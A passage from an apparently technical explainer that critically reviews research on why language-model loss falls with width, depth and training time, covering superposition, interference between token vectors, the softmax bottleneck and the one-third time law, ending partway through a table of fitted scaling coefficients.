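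Liu and colleagues conclude that the strongly represented features form something close to an equiangular tight frame. The match with κ² is weak evidence for this, because random vectors would nearly match it too. For 760 vectors in 39 dimensions, κ² is only 5% below the random average of 1/m. The variance is a better test, since it is 0 for an equiangular tight frame and about 2/m² for random vectors. In most trained networks, it was much smaller than the random value, especially when the features had similar frequencies. When the frequencies fell steeply, it was sometimes larger than the random value, so the frame is a poor description there.

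The row lengths may depend on how the experimenter trains the network. Guo and colleagues, who did not pull the rows towards length 1, found the opposite order in networks with mildly uneven frequencies (α = 0.2), where more frequent features had slightly shorter rows. In their theory, this happens because frequent features get a larger share of the dimensions and so have less interference. Their biases can then be less negative, and their rows need less extra length to compensate. A row longer than 1 therefore doesn't always mean that a network represents a feature well.

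The width exponent depends less on this division than on the overlaps between vectors. Liu and colleagues also measured the mean squared overlap across all the vectors. It was sometimes larger than 1/m, but it fell in proportion to 1/m even when feature frequencies dropped off steeply. If all features are about equally common and the vectors point evenly in all directions, this is enough to expect a loss proportional to 1/m. Shi and colleagues emphasize these two conditions in their assessment of the argument.

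### When frequencies are very skewed

In the small runs, the exponent rose above 1 once α passed about 1.5. Liu and colleagues explain the rise with the limit of m²/2. They suppose that the m²/2 most frequent features have overlaps of order 1/√m and contribute a loss proportional to 1/m. The remaining features crowd into a small part of the space. They interfere little with the frequent features, but overlap heavily with one another. In the worst case, the error when one of them is active does not shrink with width at all, so their contribution is proportional to how often they occur. For α above 1 and very large n,

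Σ_{i>m²/2} p_i ≈ ∫_{m²/2}^∞ C i^(−α) di = (C/(α−1)) (m²/2)^(−(α−1)) ∝ 1/m^(2(α−1))

This is the tail sum of weak superposition, but it starts at m²/2 instead of m, which doubles the exponent. The doubled exponent is 1 when α = 1.5, 1.5 when α = 1.75, and 2 when α = 2.

The first version of the paper combined the two cases into a rule that fitted the measurements:

α_m ≈ max(1, 2(α−1))

The derivation alone does not lead to this rule. If the loss were the sum of a term proportional to 1/m and a term proportional to 1/m^(2(α−1)), the term that falls more slowly would dominate in wide networks. The exponent would then be the smaller of 1 and 2(α−1), not the larger. It would be 0.4 at α = 1.2, where the trained networks had an exponent of 1.0, and 1 at α = 2, where their exponent was greater than 1.

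Liu and colleagues therefore need an extra assumption about training. They hypothesize that, as frequencies become more skewed, training increasingly reduces the error of the most frequent features, until most of the remaining loss comes from the rare ones. In the first version of the paper, they describe this as optimization selecting whichever kind of loss falls faster with width. They also call the rule an observation and say they cannot predict where the change occurs. In the October 2025 revision, they no longer present the rule as a result and treat the skewed case only as a conjecture.

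This caution is warranted because the crowded tail can explain only part of the exponent's rise above 1. They trained another set of networks with 1,000 features and widths m from 50 to 150. In all of these, m²/2 is larger than the number of features, so there is no crowded tail. If the tail were the only cause of the rise, the exponent would have stayed at 1 for every α. It stayed near 1 for α below 1.5, but above that it still rose somewhat, although it remained below 2(α−1).

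The original small runs are not a clean test either. At the two largest widths, 63 and 100, m²/2 exceeds the number of features, 1,000, so the tail is empty. At the other four widths, the finite number of features makes the tail shrink much faster than the formula predicts. For α = 2, the formula predicts that the tail shrinks 15-fold between widths 10 and 39, but the tail up to feature 1,000 shrinks 60-fold. The agreement with 2(α−1) over these widths may be partly a coincidence.

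Liu and colleagues suggest that rarer features may occupy gradually smaller shares of the space, which would offer another explanation without requiring a crowded group. The most frequent features would then have smaller overlaps, perhaps ones that shrink faster with width. Because these features account for most activations, the loss could fall faster than 1/m even while the average squared overlap falls only as 1/m.

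A network can give the m/2 most frequent features one dimension each and store all the others as overlapping vectors in the remaining m/2 dimensions. Errors then occur only when a rarer feature is active. For α above 1 and very large n, this happens with a frequency proportional to 1/m^(α−1), and the resulting error is proportional to 1/m. The loss of a wide network with this arrangement is therefore proportional to 1/m^α, apart from a factor that grows slowly with n.

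At α = 2, this gives the same exponent as 2(α−1). At α = 1.2, it gives 1.2, somewhat above the fitted 1.0 ± 0.1. So for skewed frequencies, geometry does not force every network to follow the 1/m law. The fitted exponent at α = 1.2 describes the arrangements that training reached over the widths Liu and colleagues tested.

The theory of Guo and colleagues supports part of this picture. Its simplest form treats all represented features alike and predicts the same loss for every α, but their trained networks had lower losses when frequencies were more uneven. They accounted for this by letting frequent features occupy more dimensions, and calculated the first correction to the loss for small differences in frequency. That correction is accurate only when frequencies are nearly equal, so it does not determine the exponent for α above 1.5.

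## Do language models behave as the account predicts?

Liu and colleagues tested their account on four families of openly available language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The models' losses fall with width at a fitted exponent of about 0.9, close to the predicted 1. It is harder to tell whether interference causes the fall, because wider models in these families are usually deeper too, and because the test uses tokens in place of unknown features.

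### The test on four model families

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so Liu and colleagues treated each token as one feature, a choice they call naive. The number of features n is then the vocabulary size, and the language-model head, which has one row per token, takes the place of W. A token's score is the inner product of its row with the final hidden state. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

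In every model, all rows of the head had a length above zero, and the vocabulary is much larger than the width. Liu and colleagues therefore concluded that all the models are in strong superposition. They then scaled each row to length 1 and computed the overlap of every pair of rows. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, but Liu and colleagues did not fit a line because the data were too noisy.

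To estimate the data exponent, they took four collections of text and the tokenizers of the four families (the programs that split text into tokens). For each of the 16 combinations, they counted how often each token appeared in a sample of a million tokens. Frequency always fell with rank approximately as a power law, with α close to 1. The rare end of the curve is uncertain because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 1, the rarest token would appear only about twice in the sample.

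An α near 1 is well within the range where toy models in strong superposition had a width exponent near 1. In weak superposition, the same frequencies would give a loss proportional to ln(n/m), which is not a power law. For a vocabulary of 50,000, widening a model from 512 to 8,192 dimensions would then remove about 60% of the width-dependent loss, compared with 94% under a 1/m law.

For the losses, Liu and colleagues ran every model on 10,000 segments of up to 2,048 tokens from each collection: Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103), books (BookCorpus), web pages (C4) and a sample of a mixed collection called the Pile. They fitted all the results together with

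L = C/m^α_m + L_rest

C and α_m are the same for every model. L_rest is the part of the loss that does not depend on model size, and it has a separate value for each of the 16 combinations of family and collection. The fit gave α_m = 0.91 ± 0.04.

This error bar is probably too small. Of the 18 fitted numbers, 16 are offsets, and each of GPT-2's offsets is estimated from only four models. Each model's results are also correlated with one another, since a model that predicts web pages well usually predicts books well.

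The fit also assumes that L_rest is constant within a family, so that its models differ only in size. This may not hold for Pythia. Izzo (2026) points out in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* that the two largest Pythia models were initialized with incorrect settings and may have trained less well as a result.

The Chinchilla models provide another estimate. Their parameter count grows with width as N ∝ m^2.52, with an error of 0.03 on the exponent. Substituting this into the loss term 1/N^α_N, with the refitted α_N of 0.35 ± 0.02, gives

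α_m = 2.52 × 0.35 = 0.88 ± 0.06

Schaeffer and colleagues found that α_N changes considerably depending on which parameters are counted. Much of that change cancels in α_m, because leaving out the embeddings makes α_N smaller but also makes N grow faster with width. The cancellation requires using the same parameter count for α_N and for the exponent relating N to width. Both estimates of α_m are about two error bars below 1.

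### From squared error to cross-entropy

Squared overlaps enter the toy model's loss directly, but Liu and colleagues needed a separate argument that they matter for cross-entropy too. They consider a context in which token i comes next and assume that the final hidden state is that token's row, scaled to length 1. This leaves out any mistakes made by the earlier layers. If s is the length of row i, the correct token has a score of s and every other token j has a score of c_j = W_i · W_j / s. The loss is

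L_i = ln(1 + Σ_{j≠i} e^(c_j − s))

When the scores c_j are small, e^(c_j) is approximately 1 + c_j + c_j²/2. When the whole sum is small too, ln(1 + x) is approximately x, and the loss becomes

L_i ≈ e^(−s) × [(n − 1) + Σ c_j + ½ Σ c_j²]

The first term in the brackets does not involve the width. The second would be zero if the rows pointed evenly in all directions, but Liu and colleagues expect it to be a small positive constant because the same text can continue in several ways. For example, both "cats" and "dogs" can follow "I like", which pulls their rows together. That leaves the third term, which contains the squared overlaps and so falls as 1/m.

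The two approximations are hard to satisfy together in narrow models. For a vocabulary of 50,000, the sum is small only if s is well above ln 50,000, or about 10.8. But the longer rows that raise s also raise the scores c_j. With s = 14 and random directions, a typical c_j is 0.15 at a width of 8,192 but 0.5 at a width of 768, which is not small.

The argument also depends on s staying the same as the width grows. In this construction, longer rows would reduce the loss without limit. Liu and colleagues reply that the next token is often uncertain, so a model must spread probability over several tokens, which very long rows would prevent. In their measurements, average row length changed little with model size, which supports their reply.

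However, the scores also depend on the length of the hidden state, which the derivation sets to 1. Standard layer normalization produces vectors of length √m before a learned rescaling. The derivation holds only if the rescaling keeps the product of the hidden state's length and the row length roughly constant, and measuring the rows alone cannot confirm that.

The expansion explains an exponent but not the size of the loss. If the 50,000 rows have equal lengths and random directions, the width-dependent part of the loss, calculated with the exact logarithm, is at most about 36/m, whatever the length of the rows. At Chinchilla's width of 8,192, this is 0.004. The size term in the refitted formula for Chinchilla is about 0.08, nearly twenty times as large. So if interference causes most of that loss, either the overlaps that matter are much larger than random ones, or most of the interference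 occurs among other features, before the hidden state reaches the head.

### Tokens may not be the right features

A hidden state has to carry information about grammar, topic and facts, and few of these correspond to a single token. Tokens also differ from the toy model's features in that only one token comes next at each position, while several features can be active at once.

Liu and colleagues reply that the vocabulary size may be only a lower bound on the number of independent things in language. If the true number is larger, the models are even further into superposition, and the 1/m law would hold up to greater widths. If tokens are the features, the width-dependent loss would stop following a power law and vanish as the width approached the vocabulary size.

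This reply keeps superposition as the explanation but gives up some of the evidence for it, because the data exponent near 1 and the overlaps near 1/m were measured on tokens, and nobody knows whether more abstract features share them. If those features had a data exponent above about 1.5, the toy model would predict a width exponent above 1.

In the theory of Guo and colleagues, a larger set of features can also raise the critical width above which the 1/m law holds. This width is about E ln(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the number active at a time. If 100 out of a million features were active at a time, it would be about 920. The narrowest models in the test would be below that width, and under the theory they would leave features out.

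### Overlaps of 1/m do not identify the cause

Random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so an untrained head filled with random numbers would pass both this test and the row-length test. The overlap measurement is still relevant, because overlaps that did not shrink in wider models would count against the account. But it only confirms a condition that the account needs and does not show what causes the loss.

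The average overlap can also include a part that does not affect the loss. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) describes earlier work which found that the rows of trained heads tend to gather in a narrow cone. These rows share a common direction, which increases all their overlaps, and this effect need not weaken as the width grows. The shared direction adds the same number to every score, which the softmax cancels. Subtracting the average row first would give a better measure of harmful overlap, but Liu and colleagues did not do this.

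### The exponent depends on the irreducible loss

A fitted width exponent describes the loss above some floor, and it depends strongly on the floor chosen. For example, a hypothetical family of models might have a loss of 3.4 at a width of 512 and 1.9 at a width of 8,192. The table shows the power law connecting these two values for several assumed floors.

| Assumed floor | Width exponent | Loss at a width of 2,048 |
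|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 2.54 |
| 1.70 | 0.77 | 2.28 |
| 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| 1.85 | 1.24 | 2.13 |

Raising the floor from 1.70 to 1.85 increases the exponent from 0.77 to 1.24. Without a floor, the exponent is only 0.21. Kaplan and colleagues fitted no floor and found α_N = 0.076. Multiplying this by the Chinchilla factor of 2.52 gives a width exponent of 0.19, less than a quarter of what Liu and colleagues obtained.

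The lower figure is not a better estimate, because some floor has to exist. Models of intermediate width help to locate it. In the example, a floor of 0 implies a much higher loss at width 2,048 than the other three floors do. But the losses implied by those three are each only 0.07 or 0.08 from the next, and differences in training could easily hide a gap of that size.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the raw losses against 1/m. Within each family and text collection, the points lay close to a straight line, and the slopes looked similar. This pattern makes an exponent of 0.2 with no floor implausible, but it does not clearly distinguish an exponent of 1 from 0.8 or 1.2.

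### Width and depth grow together

Since N is roughly 12m²ℓ, N ∝ m^2.52 means that depth grows approximately as m^0.52. Along such a series of models, a loss proportional to 1/m^0.88 is also proportional to 1/ℓ^1.7. The Chinchilla conversion therefore supports a depth exponent of 1.7 just as well as a width exponent of 0.88. In the four open families, N grows as m^2.51, so their losses have the same ambiguity.

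Kaplan and colleagues compared a narrow, deep model with a wide, shallow one, which gives a sense of how much depth matters. The models had widths of 1,600 and 4,288 dimensions, so if the whole size term were proportional to 1/m, it would be 63% smaller for the wider model. The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a size term of about 0.31 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the wider model's loss would be about 0.19 lower, a difference of roughly 8% of the total loss. The measured losses were within 3% of each other.

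Liu and colleagues accept that depth also affects the loss. They suggest that the size-dependent loss is the sum of a width term and a depth term, and that designers choose shapes close to the best one for a given parameter count. At the best shape, the two terms should be similar in size. If the width term falls as 1/m, the depth term falls with it, and the sum still looks like 1/m.

However, this argument works equally well in reverse, with depth determining the scaling and width following it. Its formula for the four families also gives the same loss for Pythia's 1-billion and 1.4-billion-parameter models, which have the same width but different depths. Fits with separate terms for width and depth, described in the next section, are a better test.

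Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, had already used this indifference to shape to argue that superposition cannot be a complete theory of how networks represent features. Katta compares two models with the same parameter count, A and B. Model B is twice as wide as A and has a quarter of its layers. The argument then runs as follows:

- By the scaling law, A and B reach the same loss.
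- If features are universal, meaning that models with equal data and equal performance learn the same features, then A and B share a set of F features.
- Summed over its layers, B has half as many hidden dimensions as A, so it must store twice as many features per dimension.
- According to a bound from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, the number of features per dimension can be higher only if the features are active less often.
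- How often a feature is active depends on the data, which are the same for both models.

Katta concludes that either universality or the completeness of superposition must be rejected. He speculates that features might occupy several layers jointly, or that some other form of compression might let their number grow with the square of the width.

The argument reaches a contradiction only if model A already packs features as densely as the bound allows. If it doesn't, model B can pack them twice as densely, with more interference.

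Katta also divides the features evenly among the layers. But each transformer layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so a feature written by an early layer can remain available to later ones. If every layer holds most of the features, the wider model has less interference, and the deeper one must compensate in some other way, such as by computing more steps.

The two models' losses are also only approximately equal. A 3% difference in a total loss of 2.3 is about 0.07, nearly a quarter of the size term of 0.31. The two models could therefore differ noticeably in the features they learn.

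Part of Katta's argument still constrains the width account. Performance follows parameter count more closely than the number of hidden dimensions, and interference alone does not explain why.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Interpretability researchers disagree about where superposition occurs, and most of the recent dispute concerns neurons. Each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose hidden units are called MLP neurons. The MLP takes the hidden state, also known as the residual stream, as input, and each active neuron adds a vector to it. The width m is the number of dimensions of the residual stream, not the number of neurons.

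Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition in neurons. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

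*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, found that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do.

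In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) believes that typical well-trained transformers without room to spare compress extra features into the residual stream, using nearly perpendicular directions, but not into their MLP neurons. Her reasons include that superposition everywhere would create too much noise and that the residual stream needs compression more.

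The width argument requires only the compression that Linsefors accepts. It concerns overlaps between directions in the m-dimensional residual stream, which the language-model head reads. Some of these overlaps are unavoidable even if each neuron has only one job. A standard layer has four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, so a model with 12 layers and a width of 768 has 36,864 neurons. Their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular in a space of 768 dimensions.

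Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small models, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger models had separate neurons for specific cars. If language models do the same, a larger model gains new features rather than only representing the same ones with less interference. Part of its improvement would then come from features that the smaller model lacked, as in weak superposition.

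The other finding is that the largest Gemma 3 model needs more neurons per token than the smallest. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold. Neurons are not the same as features in the residual stream. But if the number of active features also increases with model size, interference would fall more slowly than 1/m, because the toy model's 1/m law assumes a constant E.

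### The softmax bottleneck

Earlier research, separate from the toy model, examined whether the head is too narrow for its task. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), Yang, Dai and colleagues considered the matrix of true log-probabilities, with one row per context and one column per token. A head of width m produces a score matrix of rank at most m. If m is smaller than the rank of the true matrix minus one, the model gets the distribution wrong for at least one context, whatever its weights.

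This result supports the idea that width limits what a language model can express, but it does not give the size of the error, so it cannot predict a 1/m law. The rank limit is also less restrictive than it may appear. Godey and Artzi prove that a head with only two dimensions can give the most likely token its correct probability to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size.

Large overlaps between token vectors do not force a high loss. For example, when the next token is certain, the token vectors could be spaced evenly around a circle, with the hidden state pointing at the correct one. Neighbouring vectors would overlap almost completely, but a long enough hidden state would still separate their scores. It would have to be impractically long, because with 50,000 tokens, a gap of 1 between neighbouring scores requires scores of about 100 million. A network may therefore never learn such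 weights.

Experiments on trained models suggest that the rank of the head stops mattering much at moderate widths. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) froze several pretrained models and trained new heads of restricted rank on their hidden states, using about 150 million tokens. Performance dropped noticeably when the rank was below about 1,000, regardless of model size. They concluded that the head is not a major bottleneck in wider models.

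This counts against the view that overlaps at the head produce the whole size term. To match Chinchilla's size term of 0.08 at a width of 8,192, a 1/m law needs a coefficient of about 660. Restricting the head of a model with a width of 4,096 to rank 2,048 should then add about 0.16 to the loss, which would raise the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 17%. An effect that large would be easy to notice. Interference earlier in the network could still matter, because the frozen hidden states already include its effects.

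Izzo reached a similar conclusion with a different method. He collected about 84,000 strings from Pythia's training data and counted which tokens followed each one. He then fitted these distributions using a head of rank 2,560, which is the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and optimized the hidden state for each string freely. This fitted the distributions far more closely than even the largest trained Pythia models did.

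A head of that width could thus represent the sampled distributions much better than the models do. The comparison favours the free fit, which has to match only 84,000 contexts, whereas a Pythia model makes about 300 billion predictions during training. Izzo partly answers this objection by noting that the sampled strings occur about 254 billion times in the training data. It is still not known whether the fit would be as good with many more distinct strings.

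### Changing the head and measuring the loss

Liu and colleagues did not test whether changing the interference in a language model affects its loss. Godey and Artzi's experiment came closer to such a test than the measurements on existing models did. They trained eight models with the same transformer layers, a width of 4,096 and about 2 billion parameters, on roughly 11 billion tokens. The models differed only in the head, which Godey and Artzi built as a product of two smaller matrices so that they could vary its rank D from 32 to 4,096. Limiting the rank forces about 49,000 token vectors into D dimensions, which increases their overlaps.

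The loss fell every time D increased. The model with D = 4,096 reached the final loss of the model with D = 32 after only 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the training. Because the layers are identical, this design avoids the usual confusion between width and depth.

Godey and Artzi explain the result differently. During training, the error signal has one number per token in the vocabulary and must pass back through the head into far fewer dimensions. In trained models from five families, they found that this step removed 95–99% of the signal's norm. They argue that a narrow head therefore slows learning even if it could represent the right answer.

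To separate the effects of overlap and signal loss, they trained a model on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one random symbol. A head with two dimensions is enough in principle, and theirs had 576. The model learned the task with 1,024 symbols, but with 131,072 it did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried. Overlap does not fully explain this failure, because suitable weights exist. But overlap and signal loss both increase as the head narrows, so the experiment with eight language models cannot separate their effects.

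The size of the improvements provides a partial check. A loss term proportional to 1/D would shrink only 1/64 as much when D doubles from 2,048 to 4,096 as when it doubles from 32 to 64. Godey and Artzi report clear differences in loss between all eight models, and the average test score rose by 0.55 with the last doubling. These results suggest that something besides a 1/D term affects the wider heads. They don't rule out such a term, because Godey and Artzi did not fit a curve to the final losses and the models were still early in training.

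The nGPT architecture, which keeps hidden states and weight rows at a fixed length, performs better than a standard transformer. Liu and colleagues note that this design encourages superposition, so the result indirectly supports the account. They add that the improvement may affect the coefficient of the scaling law rather than its exponent, and a fixed length can help training for other reasons.

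In their September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements by Liu and colleagues support one interpretation of the head but do not identify what makes the loss fall throughout the network. They recommend testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the model's width or the feature statistics change.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, link specific interference to performance in a trained transformer, which is part of what such a test needs. They trained a one-layer transformer and calculated how strongly each token, position and feature acts on the others through the residual stream. They scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps, and they call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Repeating the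 scoring at several widths, with depth and training data fixed, would show whether the harm from interference weights shrinks as 1/m.

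## Depth, training time and the total loss

The 1/m law describes only the loss from limited width. Having too few layers or stopping training too early also raises a model's loss. Some of the researchers behind the width law have proposed that the loss from limited depth falls as 1/ℓ and the loss from limited training falls as training time to the power −1/3. Adding the three terms gives a formula for the total loss, and laws for parameter count and compute follow from it.

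### Three ways to use more layers

Each transformer layer adds an update to the hidden state it receives. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compare three ways in which extra layers could lower the loss:

- Compositional assembly: each layer builds more abstract features out of the previous layer's features.
- Procedural assembly: the hidden state follows a smooth path, and a deeper network takes smaller steps along it.
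- Ensemble averaging: many layers make rough attempts at the same transformation, and their errors partly cancel.

Averaging errors across layers leads to the 1/ℓ law. Suppose each of ℓ layers contributes a share 1/ℓ of the full update, with its own independent error of variance σ². The final hidden state then contains the average of these errors, whose variance is σ²/ℓ. Near the best hidden state, the loss grows as the square of the error, so the extra loss is proportional to 1/ℓ. If all the layers made the same error, adding layers would not reduce it.

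If each of ℓ layers takes a step of length 1/ℓ along a smooth path, each step has an error of about 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, they add up to about √ℓ/ℓ², or 1/ℓ^1.5. The loss scales as the square of the total error, so it falls as 1/ℓ³. Compositional assembly has no general exponent, because the gain from another level of abstraction depends on the data.

Liu and colleagues checked these exponents by training student networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer teacher of the same kind. All the networks had a width of 32, so none of the loss came from the students being too narrow. When every layer of the teacher had the same weights, its hidden state followed a smooth path, and the students' depth exponent rose to about 3 by the end of training. The exponent stayed close to 1 when the teacher's layers had independent random weights, which made the path jagged.

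An exponent near 1 can also come from unfinished training, so it does not prove that a network is averaging. With a smooth teacher, the exponent was near 1 early in training. It stayed there if the teacher's output distributions were sharply peaked, because the students then learned too slowly to finish. Language models also learn peaked distributions, and their training usually stops while the loss is still falling. Liu and colleagues set this possibility aside because they want to explain the loss that remains after training converges. The case for averaging therefore depends on what the layers of real models do.

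### The layers of language models

In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns the hidden state. The first and last layers turned it by nearly 90°, and the layers in between by roughly 26° each. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers all turned it by similar angles. The hidden states of the remaining tokens, mostly the first in a document, stopped changing early. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the hidden state less, by an angle roughly proportional to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers.

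This is evidence against compositional assembly. Under that account, easy inputs should settle early, and extra layers should add new steps without shrinking the old ones. Successive updates also pointed in only weakly related directions, unlike steps along a smooth path. Qwen2.5 and OPT models behaved similarly.

These measurements still allow some division of labour among layers. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", Liu and colleagues corrupted the input for "The Space Needle" in Pythia-12B, then restored one hidden state at a time to see which brought back the answer "Seattle". Two groups of layers mattered, an earlier one that retrieved information about the Space Needle and a later one that extracted the city. They suggest that averaging happens within such groups, and that a deeper model has larger groups rather than more of them.

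They also fitted separate terms for width, depth and data to 203 of the Chinchilla runs, and found a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. Counting only ℓ − 2 layers, because the first and last behave differently, gave 1.1 ± 0.2. A bootstrap, which repeats the fit on random resamples of the runs, gave a mean of 1.01 with a spread of 0.02. This spread is fifteen times smaller than the standard error of the original fit, and the mean differs from the fitted value, so the bootstrap may reflect how the fitting routine behaves more than what the data can determine. The standard error of 0.3 is safer to rely on, and it rules out an exponent of 3 but not one of 0.8 or 1.5.

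### Why training time enters with a power of one third

A softmax can give one token a probability near 1 only if that token's score is well above all the others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that this requirement slows training. In their single-layer toy model, a teacher and a student each multiply a random input vector by a matrix and apply a softmax, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

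Let β be the standard deviation of the student's scores and β* that of the teacher's. A large β* means that the teacher's distributions are sharply peaked. The student's weights soon point in the same directions as the teacher's but are much too short, so the rest of training consists mainly of lengthening them. The exponent then follows in four steps:

- Once β is large, the student is almost certain about most inputs. It is still unsure only where its two highest scores are within about 1 of each other.
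- Lengthening the weights stretches all the gaps between scores, so the share of inputs with such a near-tie is proportional to 1/β. Each of them adds a loss of order 1, so L ≈ c/β for some constant c.
- The slope of this loss is −c/β². Gradient descent moves β at a speed proportional to the slope, so dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β².
- Integrating gives β³ ∝ τ. Hence β ∝ τ^(1/3) and L ∝ 1/τ^(1/3).

Here τ is the dynamic time, the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as long. The derivation requires that near-ties occur and that β be well above √(2 ln n) and well below β*, where n is the number of possible outputs. It does not require a power law in the data.

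In the trained toy model, β grew with an exponent of 0.38, close to the predicted 1/3. The loss law also appeared with power-law data, with additional layers and in a network that classified handwritten digits. When Liu and colleagues added weight decay, a case the derivation does not cover, β almost stopped growing but the loss kept falling at the same rate, as the student's weights slowly rotated towards the teacher's.

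*A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) uses the near-tie argument to derive the law for a classifier with one correct label per input. The calculation includes the random noise from small training batches, and the loss exponent is still 1/3.

Kühn and colleagues also show how the distribution of training data can hide the one-third law. If training mixes many tasks and the frequency of the k-th task is proportional to 1/k^ν, the exponent of the total classification error is the smaller of 1/3 and 1 − 1/ν. It reaches 1/3 only when ν is at least 1.5. It is 0.17 at ν = 1.2 and approaches zero as ν approaches 1, which is roughly the value of ν for tokens. They suggest that Pythia could still follow the one-third law if a model of fixed size mostly refines patterns it already represents. That fits poorly with strong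 superposition, in which a model represents rare features too.

### Which softmax slows down language models?

Liu and colleagues tested the time law on Pythia's training checkpoints. They fitted each model's loss with a power of τ plus a constant. The exponents were close to 1/3. After they subtracted the constants, the curves for models of different sizes coincided. OLMo models gave similar results.

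They first attributed the law to the language-model head. However, the law requires β to be well above about 4.6 and well below the true standard deviation of the scores. They estimated that this standard deviation must be at least 6.9 to match the entropy of next-token distributions. If it is near 6.9, β has little room between the two limits. In addition, the spread of the head's scores in Pythia stopped growing while the loss continued to follow the law.

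*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026), a follow-up, locates the bottleneck in attention instead. An attention head uses a softmax to weight each earlier token's contribution to an update. The new toy model has an inner softmax, which selects among eight matrices, and an outer softmax, which produces the prediction. The loss followed the one-third law whenever at least one of the two softmaxes had to learn a sharply peaked distribution.

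In Pythia-12B, many attention heads in the later layers had very peaked weights, and the scores in some of them were still growing at roughly the 1/3 power late in training, while the scores of the language-model head were not. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model to match another model's scores using squared error, so that the loss did not involve the output softmax. The language-model head's scores levelled off, but those of some attention heads kept growing, and the loss still fell as a power law with exponent 1/3 late in training.

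This rules out the head as the only source of the law. Attention is then the likely source, but Liu and colleagues did not vary how sharply a language model's attention has to focus to check whether the exponent changes.

### From three terms to parameters and compute

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore add the three laws together:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

They hypothesize that the exponents stay fixed across a wide range of data and architectures, while the coefficients change. The sum assumes that the three kinds of error do not affect one another. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* calls the sum "semi-empirical" because each term has a theoretical argument behind it, but adding the terms is a heuristic that should become accurate for large, well-trained models.

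If every batch contains new text, and batch sizes and learning-rate schedules are comparable, τ is proportional to the number of training tokens D. The first term then becomes c_D/D^(1/3). Liu and Gore consider time more fundamental than the amount of data and conclude that more steps on good, varied data could keep lowering the loss even if some text repeats. Runs in which data and steps increase together cannot test this.

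The best shape for a given parameter count follows from N ≈ 12m²ℓ. Replacing ℓ by N/(12m²) turns the size-dependent loss into

c_m/m + 12c_ℓ m²/N

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives c_m/m² = 24c_ℓ m/N. Since N = 12m²ℓ, this is the same as c_m/m = 2c_ℓ/ℓ, or

m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ)

The width term is then twice the depth term. The best ratio of width to depth does not depend on N, so width and depth should both grow as N^(1/3). Both terms therefore fall as 1/N^(1/3), and the size-dependent loss is c_N/N^(1/3), with c_N = 3^(4/3) c_m^(2/3) c_ℓ^(1/3).

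Training takes about C = 6ND operations. For a fixed C, the product of the size term c_N/N^(1/3) and the data term c_D/D^(1/3) is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives

D/N = (c_D/c_N)³

L − L₀ = 2√(c_N c_D) (6/C)^(1/6)

Parameters and data should therefore grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from their runs. At this optimum, the data, width and depth terms of the loss are in the ratio 3:2:1. Halving the reducible loss takes 64 (2⁶) times as much compute.

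### Fits to three sets of models

Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and fitted only the coefficients, using the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer training runs.

| | Pythia | Chinchilla | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the fit | 2 smallest of 8 models, for width and depth | 10 of 245 runs, those with the least data | 80 of 404 runs, those with the highest loss |
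| Width coefficient c_m | 539 ± 52 | 381 ± 8 | not separable |
| Depth coefficient c_ℓ | 7.3 ± 1.1 | 2.98 ± 0.21 | not separable |
| Best ratio m/ℓ | 37 ± 7 | 64 ± 6 | not separable |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | 60 ± 38 | 36 ± 2 | 21.3 ± 0.5 |

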